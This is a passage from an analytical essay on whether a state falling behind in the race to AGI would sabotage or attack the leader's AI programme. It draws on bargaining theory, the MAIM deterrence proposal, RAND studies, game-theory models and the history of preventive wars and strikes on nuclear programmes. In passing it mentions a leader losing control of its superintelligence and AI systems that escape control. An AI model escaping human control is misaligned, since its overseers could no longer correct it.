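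The leader may also retaliate by attacking the laggard's AI programme. If both programmes lose two years, the laggard is as far behind as before, but it might still accept the exchange. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, notes that a state losing the race may gladly sacrifice something valuable to deprive its opponent of something more valuable. A leader that wants to deter an attack may therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to the laggard's AI industry.

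In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack suggests that governments at war will treat AI infrastructure as a target, although Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI.

### The alternatives to attacking

B has to be measured against the best peaceful option, which may be much better than doing nothing. A laggard can spend more on its own programme, pool chips and researchers with allies, copy the leader's published work, steal what is unpublished, or ask for a deal. If spies keep it within six months of the leader, the leader may never become dominant, and delaying the leader is worth little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

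An attack could also ruin these alternatives. Mueller uses the term "fast follower" for a China that lets the Americans reach AGI first and then copies them. Such a China would want American research to continue, because it would expect to put the results to better use. It would put its effort into espionage, and an attack would destroy the research it wanted to copy and lead the Americans to tighten their security.

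What outsiders know of Chinese thinking fits this fairly well. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Chinese leaders could change their minds, and they would have little reason to announce it.

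### A small share of a much larger economy

The calculation above holds the economy constant, although the leader is promising to share the proceeds of enormous growth. Suppose the two states together produce 100 a year and the laggard gets half. If AI raises their combined output tenfold while the laggard's share falls to 5%, the laggard still gets 50 (5% of 1,000). If it cares only about its income, it gains nothing from an attack that preserves the old economy and the old split, even if the attack is free and certain to work.

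How much the laggard loses depends on how its share falls. If the leader outgrows it, the laggard's output stays at 50 while the leader's climbs to 950. If the leader uses its new power to take 95% at once, the laggard's output drops to 5 and it has to wait for growth to make up the loss. At 20% a year, the rate Amodei hopes for in poor countries, that would take almost 13 years. After five years the laggard would have about 12.

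Growth also raises the value of catching up. An equal share of the larger economy would give the laggard 500 a year, ten times what it would get as a dependant. Suppose an attack gains the laggard two years, works half the time and, when it works, gives the laggard a one in five chance of drawing level. The attack therefore gives it a 10% chance of drawing level, which would bring an extra 450 a year from the third year on. That chance is worth about six and a half years of the laggard's present income. So although a tenfold rise in output makes waiting bearable, it can also make an attack attractive.

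However, a country that is already comfortable gets less from each additional unit of income. If the value of income is proportional to its square root, as in the earlier example of the winner's gains, the gamble is worth only about 1.6 years' income. This is still more than a small covert operation might cost, but much less than a major war would.

### When rank or survival matters more

A great power may dislike falling from equality to 5% even if its people are no poorer. We can give the laggard a weight k on its share of output and 1 − k on its income, and count each as 1 today. After the leader becomes dominant, the share counts as 0.1 and the income as a tenth of the growth factor G. The laggard is as satisfied as it is now if

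G = (10 − k)/(1 − k)

| Weight on share | Growth in total output needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 25% | 13 times |
| 50% | 19 times |
| 75% | 37 times |
| 90% | 91 times |
| 100% | No growth is enough |

A government that cares equally about wealth and rank needs almost twice as much growth to dissuade it from attacking as one that cares only about wealth. If it cares only about rank, no amount of medicine or money will dissuade it, and the leader would have to offer it a larger share or some say in how the leader uses its power.

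Suppose a government cares only about survival. It sees a 20% chance that a dominant rival would destroy it, and thinks an attack would halve that chance but might start a war that destroys it. It should attack only if it puts the risk of such a war below about 11%. That condition is hard to meet against a nuclear-armed rival, at least for an open attack. If the government saw a 60% chance of destruction, and an attack would still halve it, the limit would be about 43%, and much riskier attacks would seem rational.

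A promise to share would not address the fear that the leader might lose control of its own superintelligence, in which case the laggard would suffer along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues list this fear as one reason a rival might act, alongside the fear of a leader that stays in control. A laggard that fully believed the leader's promise could still want to stop the programme because it distrusted the leader's engineers. To ease that fear, the leader would need to show that its systems were safe, or slow down until it could.

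### Burdette and Demelash on the risk of attack

The closest study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND. It sets out variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports the variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) as the kind of power shift a state expects, how well its options for prevention would work, how much it would lose by using them, and whether it thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

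The first three correspond roughly to B, q and C in the formula above. The fourth affects how much the laggard would suffer under the leader. The Soviet Union's economic output was far below America's, but its growth worried Washington in a way that growth in Canada's output would not have. States tolerate shifts in power when they don't expect the other side to exploit them. A believable promise of restraint would act on this fourth variable by lowering the laggard's estimate of what it stood to lose.

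Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The risk of attack is higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Growth alone could make a laggard more willing to wait, as the tenfold example shows, but it becomes alarming if the laggard expects the leader to turn it into military power.

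They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this finding to preventive attacks, a wider category than war. Once a state has AGI to itself and its rival is about to catch up, the leader rather than the laggard is in relative decline and has reason to fear for its future. In Fearon's terms, the leader becomes B. It would also know what AGI can do rather than have to guess, and it might have less to fear from retaliation.

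If one power leads in AI on the promise of sharing the benefits later, the laggard's main safeguard against betrayal is that it could restart its own programme. But a restart might provoke the dominant power to attack. To persuade the laggard to stop, the leader would therefore have to promise to tolerate a restart if it broke its side of the deal, and the laggard would have to believe that promise as well as the promise to share.

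These are judgements from a framework, and there are no cases of AGI rivalry to test them against. An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives some further evidence. Participants debated how American security could suffer if China, rather than an American company, reached AGI first. Their views on what advantage the first state would gain affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity leaned towards countering China's AI progress. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of a war, and these were looking at the problem from Washington, so we can't assume that officials in Beijing would reason the same way. But the exercise suggests that Americans might also accept more risk if they feared falling behind.

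People who work on AI policy want governments to understand how powerful AI may become, but Clark concludes from the RAND research that governments that believe this may be more likely to attack each other. He doesn't think withholding the information from officials is obviously the answer, and it would hardly be practical, because AI companies tell investors much the same thing. Mueller asks leading states not to oversell AGI's military potential to insecure rivals, but he recognises that the American government has relatively little say in the matter.

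### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups a leader's options by which part of the attacker's calculation they change. The leader can make an attack less likely to work, more harmful to the attacker, or less attractive than leaving things as they are.

The leader can lower an attack's chance of success by spreading out, hiding, defending and duplicating its AI facilities. It has to do most of this in advance, which slows its progress, and the attacker can still look for remaining weak points. Defences are also poor at deterring very cheap attacks. In the earlier example, even if defences cut the chance of success from 50% to 5%, an attack that would gain the laggard two years is still worth about two weeks of its income, and a covert operation might cost less than that. Mueller's strategy of "protect and preempt" combines these defences with strikes on the rival's means of attack,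 which could start the war that the leader wants to avoid.

Mueller's second option, "threaten and respond", makes attacking worse for the attacker. It works best against large attacks. China would need so many strikes to cripple American AI by force that it would have to consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation, and the same is true of an American attack on Chinese AI. But nobody would expect a nuclear response to a small act of sabotage, and the victim might not be able to prove who did it. Attackers who expect to stay hidden are hard to deter with threats. However, an attack small enough to hide may not delay the leader for long.

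A promise to share belongs to the remaining approach, "reassure and reward". Mueller writes that if Beijing were enthusiastic about American leadership in AI, Washington would have no Chinese attack to deter. He considers this an ambitious hope for now and expects the approach to work better with other countries. He still thinks deterrence should include reassurance, because a state that finds peace bad enough may start a war it is likely to lose, as Japan did in 1941.

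He warns that a state can withdraw a reward as easily as a threat. Rewards work best when they are continuous, depend on the recipient's good behaviour, and leave neither side much reason to cheat. This is a reason to start sharing before the leader becomes dominant, because a laggard has more to lose by attacking if it already receives medicines or AI services than if it has only been promised future benefits. Early sharing is also risky, since technology that reassures the laggard may make it better at attacking.

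Mueller's options also conflict in other ways. A leader could reassure its rival by leaving some of its AI facilities open to attack, but it would give up protection. He favours measures without this drawback, such as better ways to trace covert attacks and quick repairs to restore service. He is also fairly optimistic about deterrence in general, because governments often quarrel but rarely fight major wars, and leaders seldom knowingly take very large risks.

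### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage. If every state foresees this, none will make such a bid. They combine MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

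The argument that a laggard would attack a rival's AI programme is partly a prediction about how great powers would behave. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into a chain of claims: China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China therefore acts to disable the American project, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

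The argument depends on every step holding. If China has an 80% chance of holding the first belief, an 80% chance of acting on it, and the United States then has an 80% chance of backing down, the chance of all three happening is only 51%. If China doesn't hold the first belief, there may be no attack to worry about, but if China acts and the United States doesn't back down, there could be a war.

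Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They don't find the basic threat credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI system from an intolerable one, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other anxiously. A state might even race faster, hoping to finish its superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

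Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine it borrows from. That doctrine kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits. They think rivals can learn a lot from spying and from the size of the projects, and should become alarmed when AI systems carry out AI research with little human help. States could also begin with espionage and covert sabotage and use force only if these failed, so the threat doesn't have to be a single devastating strike.

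The reply is convincing about the hundreds of targets, because a rival that wants to delay one training project doesn't have to destroy an entire industry. But a small attack causes only a small delay, and the rival may have to attack again when the leader is on guard. The threshold problem is harder to dismiss. Automated research is already arriving in stages, and each side could honestly disagree about whether the other had crossed the threshold. Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq suggests that states sometimes attack on suspicion when they can't see what a rival is building.

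Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would not make a promise to share believable. The laggard could demand concessions by threatening sabotage, but only until a superintelligence could protect itself and the leader. Before then, the laggard would have to use the threat either to get something that lasts or to stop the leader from becoming dominant, in which case there would be no dominant power to share the benefits.

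### Sabotage in game theory

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state decides once whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Growth is highest if both cooperate, but each state does better by choosing sabotage whether or not its rival cooperates, so both choose sabotage.

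Suppose both states get 10 if they cooperate and 5 if they sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and its victim gets 3. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whether it expects its rival to cooperate (12 instead of 10) or to sabotage (5 instead of 3).

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the contest more unstable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other in the next round. A likely explanation is that if one round could give a state a decisive advantage, its victim may never get the chance to punish it. Similarly, a promise to share loses its backing when the laggard can no longer retaliate.

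Root's final model gives more reason for hope. In it, dangers that build up for both states, such as misuse of AI or systems that escape control, can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the invented example, suppose that each act of sabotage also raises the risk of a disaster, which lowers both states' expected payoffs by 3. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 9 instead of 12, while cooperating yields 10. Against a rival that sabotages, cooperating yields 0 and sabotage yields −1. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both states cooperate without having to trust each other.

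That result holds only if both governments believe in the danger and think that sabotage makes it worse. A government might equally conclude that sabotaging its rival's reckless programme would make everyone safer, and the shared danger would then be a reason to attack.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A laggard would have less need to sabotage its rival or secure a promise to share AI's benefits if it could remain secure after the rival reached AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for this. Under the "rideout" strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear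 rivalry of the Cold War.

Frelinger and Mueller write for Washington, but their reasoning applies even better to a laggard. If preparation lets the laggard keep 20% of output instead of 5%, for example, output has to grow only two and a half times, instead of ten, to maintain its current income. The laggard would also depend less on the leader's goodwill, and fewer of its officials would see an attack as the last chance to avoid ruin.

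Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind, and prepare their societies to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He concedes that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough alone, so he relies mainly on resilience.

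His proposal rests on the view that superintelligence will come in many uneven steps, with no single moment of total advantage. If he is right, an attack at any particular moment would achieve little. But Krainin showed that a long series of small losses of power can also give a patient state reason to fight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the catastrophic risks of AI competition, including preventive war, can recur at different stages, even long after AGI arrives. To avoid war, the laggard would have to keep deciding that waiting was better than attacking.

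The spare data centres and strong defences that discourage an attack would also leave the laggard unable to punish a broken promise by interrupting the leader's programme. Rideout and MAIM therefore require opposite things of the leader's AI industry. A leader that wants to be safe from sabotage and also believed when it promises to share will have to find another way for its rival to enforce that promise.

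## If commitment problems cause wars, why are preventive wars so rare?

The balance of power between countries is always changing as economies grow at different rates, armies modernise and alliances shift, but these changes usually don't lead to war. If a coming loss of power gives states a reason to attack, we might expect far more wars than there have been. Anyone who uses this theory to predict what an AI laggard would do also has to explain why most shifts in power have been peaceful.

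For AI, we need to know how often power shifts lead to war. But wars are much easier to count than power shifts, so many of the available figures show how many wars had a preventive motive instead.

### Counting preventive and preemptive wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. His best estimate is that about 23 of them (29%) were preemptive or preventive, or roughly one every eight years worldwide. The share ranges from 19% to 33% depending on how he classified the wars.

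Lindley's method is crude, though. He counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that accepted the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. But a state can want to change a great deal and also fear decline, as Japan did in 1941, and a satisfied state can attack for reasons unrelated to decline. The attackers he identifies had, on average, less than half the power of their targets. That is odd, because Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals that are still pulling ahead. Levy treats Japan's attack on the United States as an important exception. A state already far behind in AI would be in Japan's position.

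Lindley's data also can't be used to separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars, meaning those that began mainly because the attacker thought its enemy was about to strike. He found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Even these had other motives. His result is reassuring about crises in which two governments each fear a surprise attack, but it has little bearing on a laggard that has years to consider what a rival's dominance would mean.

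### Do power shifts make war more likely?

Testing whether the preventive motive causes wars requires looking for it in periods of peace as well as in wars. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, defined the motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. A historian who studied only wars would often find the motive and might conclude that it had caused them.

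Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached a different result with a different measure. A government that attacks to prevent a shift in power acts on what it expects, so they used a statistical model to estimate each state's future power instead of relying on its observed power. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This measure is closer to what Fearon's theory describes, so their study is a better test of the theory than the earlier one.

 

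An expected shift in power can also raise the risk of war and still leave war very unlikely. If two states have a 1 in 1,000 chance of war in a given year and an expected shift triples it, their chance of staying at peace that year is still 997 in 1,000.

Levy gives another reason why statistical studies might miss the danger. Most use an index of national power built from army size, military spending, population, steel production and energy use. These change gradually, but the shifts that alarmed governments were often sudden. Japan feared what Russia could do in East Asia once it finished the Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel feared the Czech arms that Egypt bought in 1955. The index doesn't properly measure either event. It would also capture little of an AI breakthrough beyond the electricity that the data centres used.

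*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) argues that less probable but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. It also extends Lemke's study, using pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and presents evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though it makes war more expensive to finance. The effect that Lemke did not find may therefore depend on conditions his test left out.

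### Rare but long

In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) studied how bad these wars are once they start. He compared 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic era, using the shift in the balance of power between the two sides over the ten years before each war as a stand-in for fear of further decline. The table gives his model's predictions for wars that are otherwise typical.

| Power shift before the war | Median duration | Lasting over a year | Killing over 100,000 soldiers |
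|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10th percentile) | Under 2 months | About 6% | Well under 1% |
| Large (90th percentile) | About 6 months | More than a third | About 10% |

Weisiger argues that a state fighting to stop its rival's rise can't accept a settlement that lets the rise resume, so it needs an unusually large victory. The war can become harder to end if the victim never had the hostile intentions that the attacker claims to be defending itself against. The victim may then decide that the attacker is aggressive by nature and that no agreement with it would last. This is why some of the worst wars in history ended only with one side's total defeat. A laggard that attacked an AI programme out of fear could likewise convince a well-meaning leader never to share anything with it.

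The result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance without controls for things like terrain and the number of countries fighting. The measure also misses Britain's fear of Russia before the Crimean War, because Britain feared a future Russian capture of Constantinople, and it includes a few wars in which nobody seems to have feared decline. Since the sample contains only wars, it can't show that shifting power makes war more likely. But rare wars can still matter a great deal if they are severe. By Weisiger's count, the 10% of wars that were both long and intense caused 86% of all battle deaths.

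### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The best-known figure makes war look like the normal result of a power shift. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and only four avoided war. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger in such rivalries. It is named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

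Allison concedes that his sixteen cases are too few for statistics, as Hanania points out in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, so they don't establish a 75% chance of war between the United States and China. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%.

Allison's cases aren't a random sample. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects to unclear definitions, selection bias and the omission of other causes, and considers any one of these flaws fatal. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, also criticises the selection of cases and the measurement of power. Rivalries that faded away are easy to miss because less is written about them than about wars. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010 without a war, but whether that counts depends on what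 one means by a ruling power. If Allison had left out twenty comparable rivalries that ended peacefully, including them would lower the rate of war from 75% to 33%.

Some of the twelve wars also fit the theory badly. Allison treats Japan as the rising power in its rivalry with the United States, but Japan attacked. Dale Copeland, whom Levy summarises, argues that Japanese leaders chose war in 1941 because they expected their own economic and military decline after losing access to vital resources. The war may well have been preventive, but in that case Japan was the declining state, and Allison's account of a ruling power fearing a rising one reverses the roles.

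In *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap*, Wan (2026) argues that alliances are a more direct cause of such wars than power transitions. He thinks President Trump's weakening of American alliances and China's reluctance to form binding ones make war less likely, other things being equal.

### Germany in 1914

The strongest historical case for the theory is probably Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, as Copeland interprets it in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had a much larger population, was industrialising fast and expected to finish a major military expansion by 1917. On Copeland's account, German leaders wanted a major war while they could still win it, and made sure Russia mobilised first so that it would be blamed.

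The evidence of the fear is good. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". It is less certain that the government as a whole had decided on a major war. On 28 July 1914 the Kaiser suggested that Austria stop after occupying Belgrade, and two days later the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation. Many historians take this as evidence that Berlin had gambled on a local war and lost its nerve. Copeland sees the late appeals as part of the effort to blame Russia. His reading is possible, but it is hard to disprove because it treats even signs of reluctance as evidence of planning.

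Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* gives a different explanation of the First World War. In the decades before 1914, European armies glorified attack and greatly exaggerated how easy it would be. Belief in a quick victory makes a preventive war seem less destructive and a stronger neighbour seem more dangerous, so this explanation is partly compatible with the commitment problem. But if Van Evera is right, better information about modern warfare might have prevented the war even as Russia grew stronger.

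Levy adds that German generals were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without France, but feared that by 1917 they couldn't beat the two together. The alliance therefore mattered as well as Russia's growth.

The war did not save Germany from decline. Bismarck, who had unified Germany, once said that preventive war is like suicide for fear of death. An essay on History News Network argues that starting a war is the worst possible signal of a state's intentions and tends to unite other countries against it.

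### Britain and the rise of the United States

Britain faced a larger shift and made concessions instead of fighting. The American economy overtook the British one in the 1870s and was more than twice its size by 1913. Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border in 1896, let the United States build and control a canal across Central America in 1901, and lost most of its claim in the Alaska boundary dispute in 1903. It also withdrew much of its naval strength from the Americas.

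Britain's concessions to the United States fit Kim and Morrow's argument that if both sides can see a shift coming, the declining state grants the rising state's demands as the rising state's power grows, so grievances never accumulate to the point of a major war. Each concession hurt Britain much less than fighting over it would have. Britain couldn't easily have defended Canada, and it needed its ships in Europe as the German navy grew.

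American promises had little to do with this. Britain received no binding assurance that the United States would use its new power kindly. Consistent with Fearon's theory about declining states, Britain lost bargaining power, as it found over Egypt in 1956, but it kept its independence and most of its wealth. War would have been much worse. An AI laggard might also decide against war if it expected to lose only influence.

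One objection is that Britain had left it too late. Its best chance to weaken the United States was during the Civil War, when the cabinet considered proposing mediation that would probably have helped the South secede. The cabinet decided against this in 1862, long before anyone could be sure how powerful the United States would become.

### Britain, France and Hitler

Germany's rearmament in the mid-1930s was much faster and more threatening, yet Britain and France did not attack. The usual explanation is that their leaders misjudged Hitler. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue instead that British leaders understood the threat and expected to have to fight. They believed the balance had already moved in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, when German troops entered territory that the peace settlement had demilitarised. They expected British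 rearmament to reverse that shift by the end of the decade. France worried more about the German army but would not act without Britain.

On this view, Britain feared German power but expected its own weakness to be temporary. In the bargaining model, that expectation can make waiting better than attacking. Suppose the stronger state gives the weaker one this year's whole prize, takes everything while it is ahead, and then returns to an even split. With the discount factor of 0.9 used before, and a war that costs the weaker state 1, attacking now is worth 4 to the weaker state. Waiting is worth 4.28 if the bad period lasts three years and 3.95 if it lasts four. The weaker state should therefore wait if it can recover within three years.

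But a temporary advantage is also dangerous because the state that holds it may want to use it before it fades. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, since its relative strength would decline after that. An AI leader that expects its rival to catch up may be tempted in the same way.

According to Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, British leaders also held back because they doubted that even winning a war in 1936 would solve the problem. Victory might leave an unstable Europe and a peace that few people considered legitimate. Regime type may also have played a part. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, though Levy finds this too strong.

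### Can the theory explain any war?

The preventive motive almost never appears alone. Levy says he can think of no war for which it was a sufficient cause. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after the Czech arms deal, but he thinks that war also required other conditions. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examines a set of wars since 1648 and finds that rising and dominant powers fought far more often for standing than for security or material gain, and that the evidence doesn't support rationalist theories of war. His conclusion depends on judging the motives of leaders who often had several and didn't always state them honestly. If he is right, a promise of income or medicine would not give many laggards the standing they care about most.

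Since power is always shifting, someone looking back at a war can usually find a state that was declining in some respect. When a rival's rise looks permanent, like China's today, Weisiger expects the state losing ground to fear the future. When the change looks temporary, as when the 1979 revolution weakened Iran, he expects the state that has gained ground, Iraq, to attack before its rival recovers. Both readings make sense, but together they can explain an attack by either side after almost any change in power. The best protection against this is to choose the measure before looking at who fought, as Bell and Johnson did.

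Leaders may also care too little about the distant future to start preventive wars. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it uncharacteristic of politicians to gamble at unlimited stakes now for a speculative gain much later. A leader who waits avoids the political damage of starting a war and can leave the problem to a successor.

Suppose a state now gets half of the yearly prize, expects to lose all of it at some future date, and could prevent this with a war that would do it as much harm as losing one full year's prize. With a discount factor of 0.9, the war would be worth fighting even if the loss were about fifteen years away. But suppose the state's leader cares only about his time in office and has a 22% chance of losing office each year. This risk lowers his discount factor to about 0.7, so the war is worth fighting only if the loss is no more than about a year away.

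Levy cites evidence that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. Both tendencies would make preventive war more attractive than Brodie thought. Japan's gamble on war in 1941 is a good example.

### Why most shifts pass peacefully

The theory predicts much of the peace. Powell found that war requires large, rapid shifts in power, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts of this kind are exceedingly rare. Suppose two states start with equal output, one grows three percentage points a year faster, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. The faster state's chance rises from 50% to 50.7% after one year and to 57% after ten. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell's condition for war between very patient states requires a jump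 of 25 percentage points.

Krainin showed that slow shifts in power can add up. But if we apply his test to this example with a discount factor of 0.99, war follows only if it would destroy less than about 3% of the prize. Most wars would destroy more than that, so ordinary differences in growth should rarely cause preventive wars, even between patient states.

Governments also choose which power shifts to attempt. If fear of attack deters visible military projects, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, then most of the peaceful shifts we observe are ones that the rival could tolerate. Suppose 40 governments each consider a project large enough to provoke an attack. Fear of attack leads 36 to drop it, and rivals attack two of the four that go ahead. A historian would count two preventive wars, although fear of attack had also stopped 36 projects.

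Some rising states hide their growing strength or try to look harmless. Germany hid its rearmament for years before Hitler announced it in 1935. Before the First World War, German naval planners worried that Britain might destroy their new fleet before it was strong enough to defend itself, as it had seized Denmark's fleet in 1807.

This selection argument is a serious reply to the low count of wars, but it could make the theory impossible to disprove if peace is always taken as proof that the threat worked and war as proof that it failed. Testing the argument would require records of governments that abandoned or slowed projects because they feared an attack. Levy notes that most case studies neglect the rising side, so there is less of this evidence than there should be.

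### A shift larger than any on record

The bargaining model predicts peace when a shift in power is below a certain threshold and war above it, so the low rate of war after ordinary shifts is weak evidence about shifts above the threshold. That rate is a sensible guide if AI progress turns out to be gradual and other countries keep up, but a poor guide to the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

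Suppose a forecaster gives an ordinary shift in power a 1% chance of leading to war. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will produce a shift far outside the historical record, and a 30% chance that the lagging power would attack if that happened. Her overall estimate is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of it comes from the unprecedented case. She could reasonably choose other numbers, but past wars would give her little evidence for checking them.

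Very fast growth alone would not necessarily lead to preventive war. If one of the two equal economies in the example grew by 30% a year and the other by 5%, war would follow by Krainin's test if it destroyed less than about 25% of the prize, compared with 3% before. This is much more dangerous, but a nuclear war would destroy far more than a quarter of what the two states were disputing. The greater risk is that the laggard attacks, wrongly believing it can keep the attack limited.

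Levy reports Copeland's argument that preventive war is more likely when two states are much stronger than the rest than when there are several great powers. With only two such powers, a declining state finds it harder to recruit allies strong enough to deter its rival, and it has less reason to fear that a third power will take advantage of its weakness after a war. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries in AI, so whichever fell behind would have few partners who could make it safer to wait than it would otherwise be.

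The leader can still influence how large and sudden the shift is. Rising states often avoided attack by growing slowly, dropping their most alarming projects or settling disputes. A government that races for a decisive lead gives up much of that protection, and it can't assume its rival will be as patient as Britain was with the United States.

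## What do attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Since 1941 several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. A country behind in AI would face a similar decision, so these cases are a better guide to its choice than wars in general. The attacker fears one particular project, has limited time to act, and can usually hope only to delay it.

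### Who attacks, and whom

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made no clear difference.

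The result for past conflict is fairly solid. The estimated effect is almost three times its standard error, and Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. Their rerun confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases, and the analysis covers few attacks.

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons, mostly during ongoing wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) found only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann also describes about nine occasions when governments seriously considered an attack but held back. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant but then called it off.

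These cases suggest that the expected consequences of an attack influence leaders more than the statistics imply. Indian officials feared that other countries would condemn them, and President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". With so few attacks, a statistical test can easily miss an effect like this.

For the United States and China, the finding about past conflict is reassuring, since their armies last fought each other in Korea in 1953. The finding about autocracy gives more reason to expect an American attack on a Chinese programme than a Chinese attack on an American one. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities came under attack was non-democratic. But this may partly reflect alliances, since Britain and France were democracies when they built their bombs, and the countries best able to stop them were their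 allies.

### China in 1964

President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively because of its ideology and form of government. According to Fuhrmann, his officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the programme, or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

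In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China carried out its first test a month later. The Americans had thought the military consequences of an attack would be too serious, and they couldn't be sure of hitting the right places. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese device used enriched uranium. A State Department study had also concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power.

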